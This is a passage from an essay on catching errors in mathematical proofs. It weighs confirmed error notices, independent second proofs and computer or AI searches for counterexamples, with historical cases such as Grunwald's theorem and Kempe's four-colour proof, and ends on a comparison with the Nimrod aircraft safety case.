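Automatic notices should go out only after someone has confirmed the error. If ten papers (an invented figure) cited each of the 1,109 papers that DeepMind's AI flagged, sending a notice for every flag would produce about 11,000 warnings, many of them caused by bad translations. Authors would soon learn to ignore them. After a confirmed notice, an author still has to work out whether her proof needs the part of the cited result that was wrong.

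### Second proofs

A second proof helps only if it is unlikely to contain the same mistake. Poincaré's 1910 proof of the Italians' fundamental theorem used analysis, so it wasn't affected by their mistake about infinitely close curves. Whaples, however, missed the same exception as Grunwald when he gave a second proof of Grunwald's theorem.

A second proof is the safeguard that takes the most work when people do it. Aschbacher and Smith needed eight years and 1,221 pages to classify the quasithin groups. AI systems can produce second proofs much faster, and OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within the same month. But two proofs may share a misunderstanding if they come from one model, or from two models trained on the same faulty papers. A second proof is most useful where machine checking is impractical, because it adds little except insight to a sound Lean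 proof of the right statement.

### Searching for counterexamples

Grunwald's error would have been easy to find with a modern computer. A program could go through every whole number $a$ from 2 to 100 and every $n$ up to 10, skip the cases where $a$ is the $n$th power of a whole number, and test whether $a$ is an $n$th power modulo each prime below 1,000. This takes fewer than 170,000 simple tests, and the only pair that passes for every prime is $a=16$, $n=8$. In the 1930s, someone would have had to do the tests by hand.

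AI systems can search where such a simple program wouldn't help. Adamczewski (2026), in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, tested models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. A model succeeded only if it proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. The best model settled 147.

Counterexamples are also quick to check. Castillo-Ramirez points out that he can verify in a few minutes that a lemma fails for $n=2$, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks.

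Searching for counterexamples to a theorem cannot expose a flawed proof if the theorem is true. Such a search would have found none for the four colour theorem or the classification, and a long, fruitless one might have made people trust the bad proofs more. Checkers have to look for counterexamples to the steps of the proof instead, as Heawood did when he drew a map on which Kempe's swaps fail.

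*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes a similar example. Mathematicians in the 1950s had several supposed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin constructed a non-polynomial map that was a counterexample to all of the proofs. The conjecture covers only polynomial maps, so his example showed that the proofs were wrong but not that the conjecture was false.

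A search that finds no errors is only weak evidence that a proof is correct, because nobody knows how often these systems miss one. It is still useful as a first check before a more thorough one. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals run a search on every submission and ask referees to examine any concrete objection.

None of these mathematical checks would have replaced an inspection of the Nimrod. A stricter record might have helped, because BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open. Software could have prevented anyone from marking the safety case as complete until those hazards were dealt with, much as Lean gives a warning when a proof contains a placeholder. But only people who worked on the aircraft could have reported how often its fuel couplings leaked.
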